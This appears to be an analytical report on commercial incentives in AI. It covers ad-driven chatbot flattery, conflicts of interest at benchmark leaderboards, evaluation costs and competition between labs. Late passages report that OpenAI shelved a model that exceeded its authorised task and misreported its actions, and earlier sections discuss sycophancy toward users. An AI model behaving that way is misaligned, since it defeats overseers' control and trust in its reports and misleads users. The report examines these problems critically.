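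Adverts also make some conversations more valuable than others. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that ChatGPT's ad system interprets what a person wants over several turns and then runs an auction among advertisers. A longer conversation about buying a sofa could therefore be worth more than a short one, because it reveals more about what the person might buy. OpenAI keeps adverts out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), so the conversations in which flattery is most dangerous shouldn't earn advertising money directly, although they can still get people into the habit of returning.

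Advertisers care mainly about sales. One of OpenAI's measurement partners found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each new customer through ChatGPT than through its usual paid search adverts. However, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies had complained of weak results days before OpenAI announced the $1B milestone. Because advertisers want proof of sales, OpenAI benefits directly from attracting people who are ready to buy, and only indirectly from keeping them talking.

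OpenAI has promised that adverts won't influence ChatGPT's answers and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." According to a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the promise about time is harder to keep than the company's other commitments. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) similarly writes that once a company makes money from adverts, "it’s hard not to optimize for more ads". The promise about time also doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI openly tracks and which give it more chances to show adverts.

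In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is reassuring about the adverts, but it is weak evidence about whether the chatbot flatters users, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more.

### Design or side effect?

Tuning for engagement is deliberate if a company chooses a model because it brings people back, knowing that its answers are no better, but flattery can also be a side effect of aiming for answers that people like. The April 2025 update looks more like a side effect, because OpenAI trained on approval and had no launch test to show what this did to the model. But OpenAI chose to release the update, and if the employees' accounts are accurate, it counted return visits in the update's favour while staff were discussing the model's flattery. OpenAI now knows that training on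 approval can have this effect, so it could not claim ignorance if the same thing happened again.

OpenAI's records could settle the question. They would show whether return visits or session length ever served as a reward signal, and which version the company released when one did better on the new sycophancy tests and another brought more people back. If OpenAI repeatedly chose the version with more return visits, it would be hard to call the flattery accidental.

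OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT first in the United States and planned to expand them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand a few months later. Researchers who had put the same personal questions to ChatGPT in each country throughout that period could check whether flattery, or invitations to keep chatting, increased first where adverts came first. They could also compare plans with and without adverts, as long as both used the same model and settings.

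A longer trial would show whether flattery keeps people using a chatbot in the long run. OpenAI could give a random group of users a more candid version for six months and count how many still used it at the end. If the candid version reduced visits in the first week but not in the sixth month, a company focused on long-term use would have no commercial reason to flatter.

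## Who runs the leaderboards, and who pays for them?

Organisations that rank AI models have costs to cover, and several sell services to the developers they rank. This gives them an incentive to keep those developers happy, but it is not evidence that anyone has changed a ranking for money.

### Arena's path from university project to company

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS, the research group behind it, stated in its policy (2024) that the website, model-serving software and ranking method were all open source, so anyone could copy the whole platform at the time. The Next Web reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that the project became a company in April 2025 and started selling a service called AI Evaluations that September.

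In January 2026 LMArena (2026), as the company was then called, announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly three times its value in May 2025. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026. This figure is one month's revenue, about $8.3 million, multiplied by twelve. Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly. The October investors valued Arena at about 31 times the annualised figure, so they evidently expect it to sell much more.

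LMArena's *New Product* lists what developers and other companies buy: detailed analyses of how people judge a model, samples of the feedback, and agreed delivery dates. The Next Web reports that Angelopoulos has said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which help developers improve their models with human feedback. So developers can pay Arena to learn how to please its voters, and Arena's public ranking measures whether they succeed. The voters had cast 82 million votes by June.

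Arena promises to rank every released model by the same method, "regardless of any commercial interest". Even under the same rules, a developer that buys a detailed account of why voters reject its answers has an advantage over one that doesn't, and privately testing several variants adds to that advantage. Arena offers flexible prices to non-profits and developers of open models, which may narrow the gap.

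Unreleased models also take up votes. Arena requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Arena reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased, but a public model that appears in fewer battles still has a less certain score.

Arena's investors also have stakes in the companies it ranks. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI. These stakes don't all favour the same company, but all of Arena's investors gain if people keep following its rankings.

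There is no public evidence that a payment has changed a rank on Arena. Its handling of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 was a good sign of independence, but Arena had no paid evaluation service then, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a large customer now.

### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis was still a side project in a Sydney basement in 2024, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Standout's recruiting page, *artificial analysis*, lists the company's total funding as $3.5 million, less than 1% of what Arena has raised. It lists Nat Friedman (Meta), Andrew Ng (Amazon) and Adam D'Angelo (OpenAI) among the backers.

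Artificial Analysis sells data and reports. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a basic subscription at $417 per person per month, billed yearly, with negotiated prices for large organisations. The company also sells private benchmarking and launch support to developers whose models it ranks. In a 2025 brochure, it promised to strengthen a launch with "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation".

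Artificial Analysis says providers can't pay for results, changes of method or a place on the website. Its co-founder George Cameron told the podcast Latent Space that it also has a "mystery shopper policy", under which it runs tests through accounts that developers can't recognise. The policy should catch a developer that gives known evaluators a better version of its model. It doesn't address the company's own interest in pleasing customers, and outsiders have to take the company's word that the checks happen.

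Five of the nine tests in the Intelligence Index are private, and they make up 60% of the score, according to Artificial Analysis's published method. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Outsiders can rerun the other four tests.

Some private tests come from other companies. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and repair security flaws. The AI company Collinear AI and the web company Vercel each contributed a private test. IBM and NVIDIA, which both develop AI models, advised on the index's scope and method. They could help design the method even though Artificial Analysis's policy barred them from paying to change it. Readers know about these roles because Artificial Analysis named its partners at the launch.

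### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that relies mainly on grants but also does paid work for AI companies. In November 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve, without saying that OpenAI had paid for them.

Epoch AI disclosed the funding on December 20, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then the group's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

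OpenAI owned the first 300 problems and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them. Nobody has shown that it broke this agreement. Still, readers who saw the benchmark in November could not have known that one of the companies it would rank had paid for it and could see most of the answers.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, below the score OpenAI had announced in December. The released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computation, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that OpenAI, its funder, can't have liked.

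The 50 hidden problems are only a weak check on contamination. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone can easily produce a ten-point gap between its scores on those 50 and on the other 250. Only a gap of about 13 points or more would be good evidence that the model had an advantage on the problems OpenAI could see.

### Tests built by developers and data vendors

Developers also build their own benchmarks. In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), models produce work such as reports and spreadsheets, and professionals compare this work with that of human experts. Google DeepMind's FACTS (2025) tests factual accuracy. Amazon tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses.

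Data vendors, which sell human-made training material to developers, also build benchmarks. Scale AI created SWE-bench Pro, the test that OpenAI recommended after it gave up SWE-bench Verified. Surge AI runs Hemingway Bench, in which professional writers compare pieces of writing without knowing which models wrote them.

| Benchmark | What the owner may gain | Did the owner's model lead? |
|---|---|---|
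| GDPval (OpenAI) | Influence over which office skills developers compete on | No, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch |
| FACTS (Google DeepMind) | Attention to factual accuracy | Yes, Gemini 3 Pro led in December 2025 |
| Amazon's coding test | Evidence that Ergo handles real work cheaply | No, Ergo trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 20 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (Scale AI) | Demand for coding data | Scale sells no competing model, but Meta owns 49% of the company |
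| Hemingway Bench (Surge AI) | Publicity for its writers | Surge sells no competing model |

OpenAI and Amazon made their tests more believable by publishing results in which a competitor won. Google's win on its own FACTS benchmark is harder to interpret, because Google may have chosen to test what its models already did well or may have worked hard to improve a quality it considered important. Google also owns Kaggle, which hosts the FACTS leaderboard and keeps some of the questions private.

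A company can also influence competition through its own test without winning it. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner of Surge AI argues that choosing the tasks and defining success is partly a product decision, because it expresses a view of what AI should do. GDPval, for example, judged work produced from a single request. Companies may also withhold internal tests on which their models do badly, so the tests they publish may favor their models.

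Data vendors profit from weaknesses in models. With HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI found one such weakness and showed that training could reduce it. The research was useful, and it also helped advertise Scale AI, which sells training data. Heiner at Surge criticises the benchmark APEX because some of its expected answers contradict the files given to the model. These faults are real, but he also has a commercial reason to look for them, since APEX comes from Mercor, a competitor of Surge.

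### What a good test costs

Heiner estimates that a coding benchmark with 1,000 tasks would cost $15 million. Each task would take an engineer 60 hours. At $500,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, an engineer costs $250 an hour, so each task would cost $15,000. Replacing a third of the tasks every year, as models gradually become able to solve them, would cost another $5 million.

A smaller test costs less but gives noisier scores. The table applies Heiner's price to tests of three sizes, including the 66-task Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index. The last column shows the standard error due to the choice of tasks for a model that can solve half of all such tasks.

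| Tasks | Cost to build | Yearly cost of replacing a third | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | $1 million | $0.3 million | 6.2 points |
| 250 | $3.8 million | $1.3 million | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | $15 million | $5 million | 1.6 points |

Heiner works for a company that sells expert-made data, so he benefits if people believe that good tests require expensive experts. His $2 million estimate is also hypothetical, based on 1,000 tasks that each take 20 hours at $100 an hour.

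But the cheaper alternatives have problems. Heiner warns that models may have memorised public material, that AI-written tasks may be limited to what AI can already do, and that cheap workers may lack the necessary expertise. Checking the tasks also takes skilled work. In his example from AutomationBench, the model must enter a phone number, but the scoring program accepts only one format, which the instructions don't specify. Claude Fable gets the task right 80% of the time but scores 20%, the same as the much weaker Claude Haiku, which makes real mistakes.

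Running a test can also be expensive. ARC Prize's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra, covering six reasoning settings and two harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the cost of testing reasoning models is making evaluation difficult for startups and academic labs.

Few independent organisations can afford this. The $3.5 million that Artificial Analysis has reportedly raised would pay for about 233 of Heiner's tasks, and it would need the revenue from about 1,000 basic subscriptions to cover the $5 million a year for replacements. Anthropic spent about as much as the full $15 million every seven hours on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026.

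There are obstacles besides money. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about building meaningful tests for the best models (Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*).

### Can developers fund fair tests?

Given these costs, developers can reasonably argue that evaluation depends on their help. OpenAI funded hundreds of difficult mathematics problems. It also released some of GDPval's tasks, and Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of that test. Evaluators also can't test a closed model before its release unless the developer gives them access.

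This is a good argument for charging developers, but not for secrecy or for showing them the answers. Companies also pay the auditors who check their accounts, and in many countries the law limits what else those auditors may sell them. Leaderboard companies seem to face no comparable limits on selling advice to the developers they rank. Evaluators can also accept access from developers without charging them, as METR does. It relies on donations, although it has used free access and computing credits from developers.

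Outsiders can check some safeguards for themselves:

- **Ranking code and votes.** Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. Anyone can test the formula, but nobody outside can reproduce the full ranking from only some of the votes.
- **Records of changes.** Arena logs changes to its method. Readers can see whether a change came shortly before a large developer's launch and helped its model.
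- **Repeat tests.** Anyone with enough money can rerun the public parts of the Intelligence Index through an ordinary account. A large difference from the published scores would need an explanation.
- **Funding statements.** Readers can check whether a benchmark's first publication names who paid for it, who owns the questions and who can see the answers. FrontierMath's did not.

Promises that sales staff don't influence rankings are much harder to check. A leaderboard could make this easier by showing which developers are paying customers and what share of the leaderboard's revenue each provides. Researchers could then test whether models rise in the rankings after their developers become customers by more than independent tests of the same models would predict.

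## How do benchmark rankings change competition between AI labs?

Leaderboards let customers and rivals compare a new model with the best existing ones within days. Unknown developers can use them to prove themselves, all developers get the same target, and a company that has fallen behind can't hide it for long.

### A way in for newcomers

In Arena's blind votes, a developer without a famous name can compete with Google. In mid-November 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had 1488 points on Arena's overall ranking, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527. At that 39-point gap, voters would prefer Carbon's answer only about 56% of the time. Moonshot can use this result as evidence for customers who wouldn't trust its own tests.

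Companies that have lost credibility can also use rankings to regain it. Meta damaged its credibility with the Llama 4 launch, but around the start of September 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 overtook every Google model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Shao (2026) reports in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, celebrated on X by asking "gemini who?"

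A good rank gets a newcomer noticed, but it may not bring in much money. Nagle and Yue found that OpenRouter customers often used closed models even when an open one scored higher and cost less.

### When developers become alike

A ranking also tells developers which abilities count, which could lead them all to build the same kind of model. Raman, Fang and Chen (November 2026) study this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. In their model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as coding and writing, and tries to win as many comparisons with rivals as it can. With one rival, its payoff is

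payoff = Σ *w*ₖ × P(win on capability *k*) − cost of total investment,

where *w*ₖ is the weight that the evaluation gives to capability *k*.

Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each capability can end up with identical models, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, coding and writing count equally. Developer A gets four times as much from investing in coding as developer B does, and B has the same advantage in writing. Each does best by investing one unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness. A then wins two thirds of the coding comparisons and one third of the writing comparisons, so each developer wins half overall.

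If both developers had A's talent for coding and B's for writing, each would invest 1.25 units in each capability, and their models would be identical. Each would still win half the comparisons, but at two and a half times the cost. Users would benefit because investment in this theoretical model improves real ability, unlike spending on tuning for the test.

An evaluator's choice of weights can make models more alike, even when their developers have different strengths. In one example, a single capability carries 65% of the weight. Two developers reach it through different kinds of work, but their models end up with almost the same balance of abilities.

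The contest can also reach a stable outcome, because a slightly better model wins only slightly more comparisons. In the tuning race in *Leaderboard Incentives*, by contrast, a tiny lead wins the whole reward for a higher rank. The researchers show that a stable outcome exists if the gains from extra investment shrink enough as investment grows, and that it can disappear if voters notice even very small differences between models.

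Diminishing returns on investment can also help rivals catch up. A developer that is behind in coding may be able to improve more cheaply than the leader can. The model doesn't guarantee that rivals will catch up, since a leader can keep investing more or have lasting technical advantages.

### What the rankings show

Raman and colleagues looked for these patterns in Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories of request, including coding, maths and creative writing. They also used 620 days of token counts from OpenRouter.

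One study found little sign that developers were all building the same kind of model. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, the average pair of developers was about as similar as expected by chance. Some pairs did have similar profiles. Google and Meta were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations but weak in coding and maths, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both relatively strong at following instructions. Developers' profiles became more specialised at first and then less so.

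Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind, according to a study of 106 cases in which a new model became its developer's best. A 10-point larger gap behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement there, give or take about 2.3 points.

Chance could create some of this pattern. If a model's coding score is 10 points too low by chance, its gap looks 10 points too large, and its successor appears to improve by 10 points more than it really does. The researchers corrected for this, and the result barely changed. They also split 116,257 Arena battles into random halves and found that chance alone produced only about 1 point of apparent improvement per 10 points of gap.

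Once the researchers accounted for the quality of a developer's old model, they found no evidence that the best rival's strength predicted the quality of the new one. This is a more serious problem for the idea that rivalry drives the improvement. Developers may work on their weak areas because those are easier to improve or because customers complain about them, and they might do so even without a leaderboard.

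The leading model's advantage has also narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, its lead shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, 61% over the 20th and 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Part of this narrowing could come from how Arena measures quality. If voters can no longer tell good answers apart on everyday questions, scores will bunch together even when abilities differ.

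Models within 150 points of the leader took 70% of the observed OpenRouter tokens. But 150 points is a wide range. Voters would choose the leader over a model 150 points lower about 70% of the time, and in November 2026 the 29th model on Arena was only 45 points behind the leader. The result therefore fits the earlier finding that most usage goes to models well below the best.

Use also spread across more companies. The researchers measured this with the "effective number" of developers, which rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This number is four if four developers each have 25% of tokens, but about 1.9 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

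Raman and colleagues warn that none of this shows that rankings caused the convergence. Competition and model development change together, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They add that different scores in Arena's categories may not mean noticeably different results for users.

### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 shows more directly how a rival's scores can affect a company. Google released the model in November 2025, and it beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks, including a set of very hard exam questions, according to Search Engine Journal. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The aim was to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse, and encouraged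 staff to transfer temporarily to ChatGPT.

These early reports don't mention a leaderboard goal, but later ones do. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes Altman as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more ambitious research. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* (Tangermann), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, quotes Altman's memo: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Altman also made user feedback a priority in the memo, calling for "better use of user signals".

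This is strong evidence for claim 3, but a company can try to lead Arena by building a better model. Tangermann expects the focus on user signals to make ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI had good reason to worry about flattery after its experience with thumbs-up ratings in April 2025. But user signals can also reveal slow or wrong answers. The quotations don't show which signals Altman had in mind or whether OpenAI planned to train on them.

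The memo is also evidence against a simple version of claim 5. After losing on benchmarks, OpenAI moved staff to work on speed and reliability, which exam scores don't measure. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after the memo and regained the lead on many benchmarks. That was too little time for OpenAI to have developed the model in response to the code red. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and the extra resources had helped with the launch.

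Their figures also show that ChatGPT's use had changed little by then. Its website had 5.84 billion visits in November, down from about 6 billion in October, but November is a day shorter, so daily visits were roughly unchanged. Gemini's website had 1.35 billion visits, up 14.3% from October. The Gemini app had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by Google's third-quarter results, before Gemini 3 came out. Gemini 3's benchmark scores can't explain that growth, but Google's popular image generator, released in August, might.

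Altman may have been reacting to a fear of losing business. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, OpenAI would lose its business of selling model access to other companies. An employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding products did not expect developers to leave en masse.

### The autumn of 2026

Google's own lead didn't last either. The table follows its position on the Intelligence Index through 2026.

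| Time in 2026 | Google's best or newest model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First, by 4 points |
| August | Gemini 3.1 Pro and small "Flash" models | About 15 points behind the leaders |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

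The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied the figures for February and August. In July, Google announced that it would release new models or updates almost monthly, according to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*. It then exceeded that pace, with four releases in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Carbon had ranked first for at most three weeks when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both passed it.

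Most customers couldn't buy Gemini 4 Carbon when it first ranked first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google was offering it only to selected users, at half price. Google had launched Gemini 4 Argon the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the discount made Argon 40% cheaper per task than GPT-6 Astra, but at the standard price Argon would cost about 20% more. An early ranking can still help a developer by leading customers to delay signing with a rival.

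Google's improvement in coding fits the pattern of labs catching up in their weak areas. Shao reports that the company had been moving researchers and computing power into coding since the start of the year. Its co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that the coding work was a step towards AI that improves itself, so Google had a reason to pursue it besides improving its rank.

The index changed while labs were competing on it. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version that gave more weight to private questions, to make it harder to game, and dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models had nearly mastered it. The company had held back changes during recent launches to keep the index stable, but decided that models were improving too fast to wait. By late October it was using version 5. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61.2 in OpenAI's launch announcement to 53 at the end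 of September, probably because the tests had become harder.

Smaller models get attention by leading narrower comparisons. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) presented Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that anyone can download, as on the "Pareto frontier" for intelligence and size, meaning that no model in the comparison was both better and smaller. It scored only 20 on the index. Size here is the number of internal values a model uses for each token, which strongly affects the cost of running it. A developer with no chance of leading the whole index can advertise a place on such a frontier. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat the top-ranked Carbon on a test of office projects.

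### Does the race shorten safety work?

A developer that delays a launch for more safety testing may lose its place to a rival. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* makes this point about OpenAI in August 2026, when competition was "measured in weeks". Sam Altman had just told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

OpenAI soon faced such a choice over GPT-6.1 Astra, which it planned to release in October. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two smaller models later that month. Observers expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

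OpenAI shelved its newest model after it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Headline scores mostly don't measure these qualities, so OpenAI gave up a likely gain in rank because of weaknesses that few leaderboard readers would have noticed.

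This is good evidence that competition doesn't always override safety tests. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product, and OpenAI could have lost customers by selling it. The decision also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra remained on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November and ranked second on the Intelligence Index.

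Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. OpenAI chose the tests and the passing standard, and could relax either under more pressure. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper before OpenAI confirmed it, so outsiders may not hear about other models that narrowly passed or failed.

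OpenAI has since described its checks for research, staff use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Fast releases don't by themselves show that a company has cut safety work. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, and a small update may need less new testing than a new generation. A company can also test one model while it trains the next.

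Developers could publish how many days they spend on safety tests before each release and which results would stop a launch. If testing time repeatedly fell after a rival took the lead, and the new models weren't just minor updates, competition would be a likely cause. Neither Google's release dates nor a single cancelled model can show that competition shortens testing.

### What decides sales when models are close

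Because different tests rank the same models differently, several companies can each advertise a first place, and a small lead on one test means little. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 came first on the Intelligence Index but seventh on Arena, where only two points separated seventh place from tenth. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite that model's weak software engineering, and called Neon "overrated".

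Many customers may care more about price and speed than about one extra point on the index. At standard prices, Neon costs 17% less per task than Carbon and takes about 21 minutes instead of 36. Neon's launch coverage also stressed speed and price, as in Constantin's (2026) *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*.

Distribution can matter even more. Google has nine products with more than a billion users each, and when it replaces the model in its Gemini app, people get the new one without comparing models. The economist Ajay Agrawal told Kahn and colleagues that people were moving to Gemini partly because Google had built it into everything. OpenAI benefits from people's habits. Around the time of the code red, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the product had about 70% of the market for AI assistants, although Gemini 3 led on benchmarks.

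A company's sales can also grow without a leading model. Shao reports that Google's service for software developers processed about 22 billion tokens per minute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google released no new flagship in that quarter, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the cheaper Flash models as its "workhorse" series. The company also said it was short of computing capacity, which limits what it could earn from a higher rank.

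Rank could matter more if customers found it easier to switch models. Several business leaders told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026) that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could change providers. These companies can switch quickly when a better model appears, but they can also switch for a lower price or wait a few weeks for the next release. A one-point benchmark lead is most likely to win the sale when the models cost about the same and the buyer has no time to test them.
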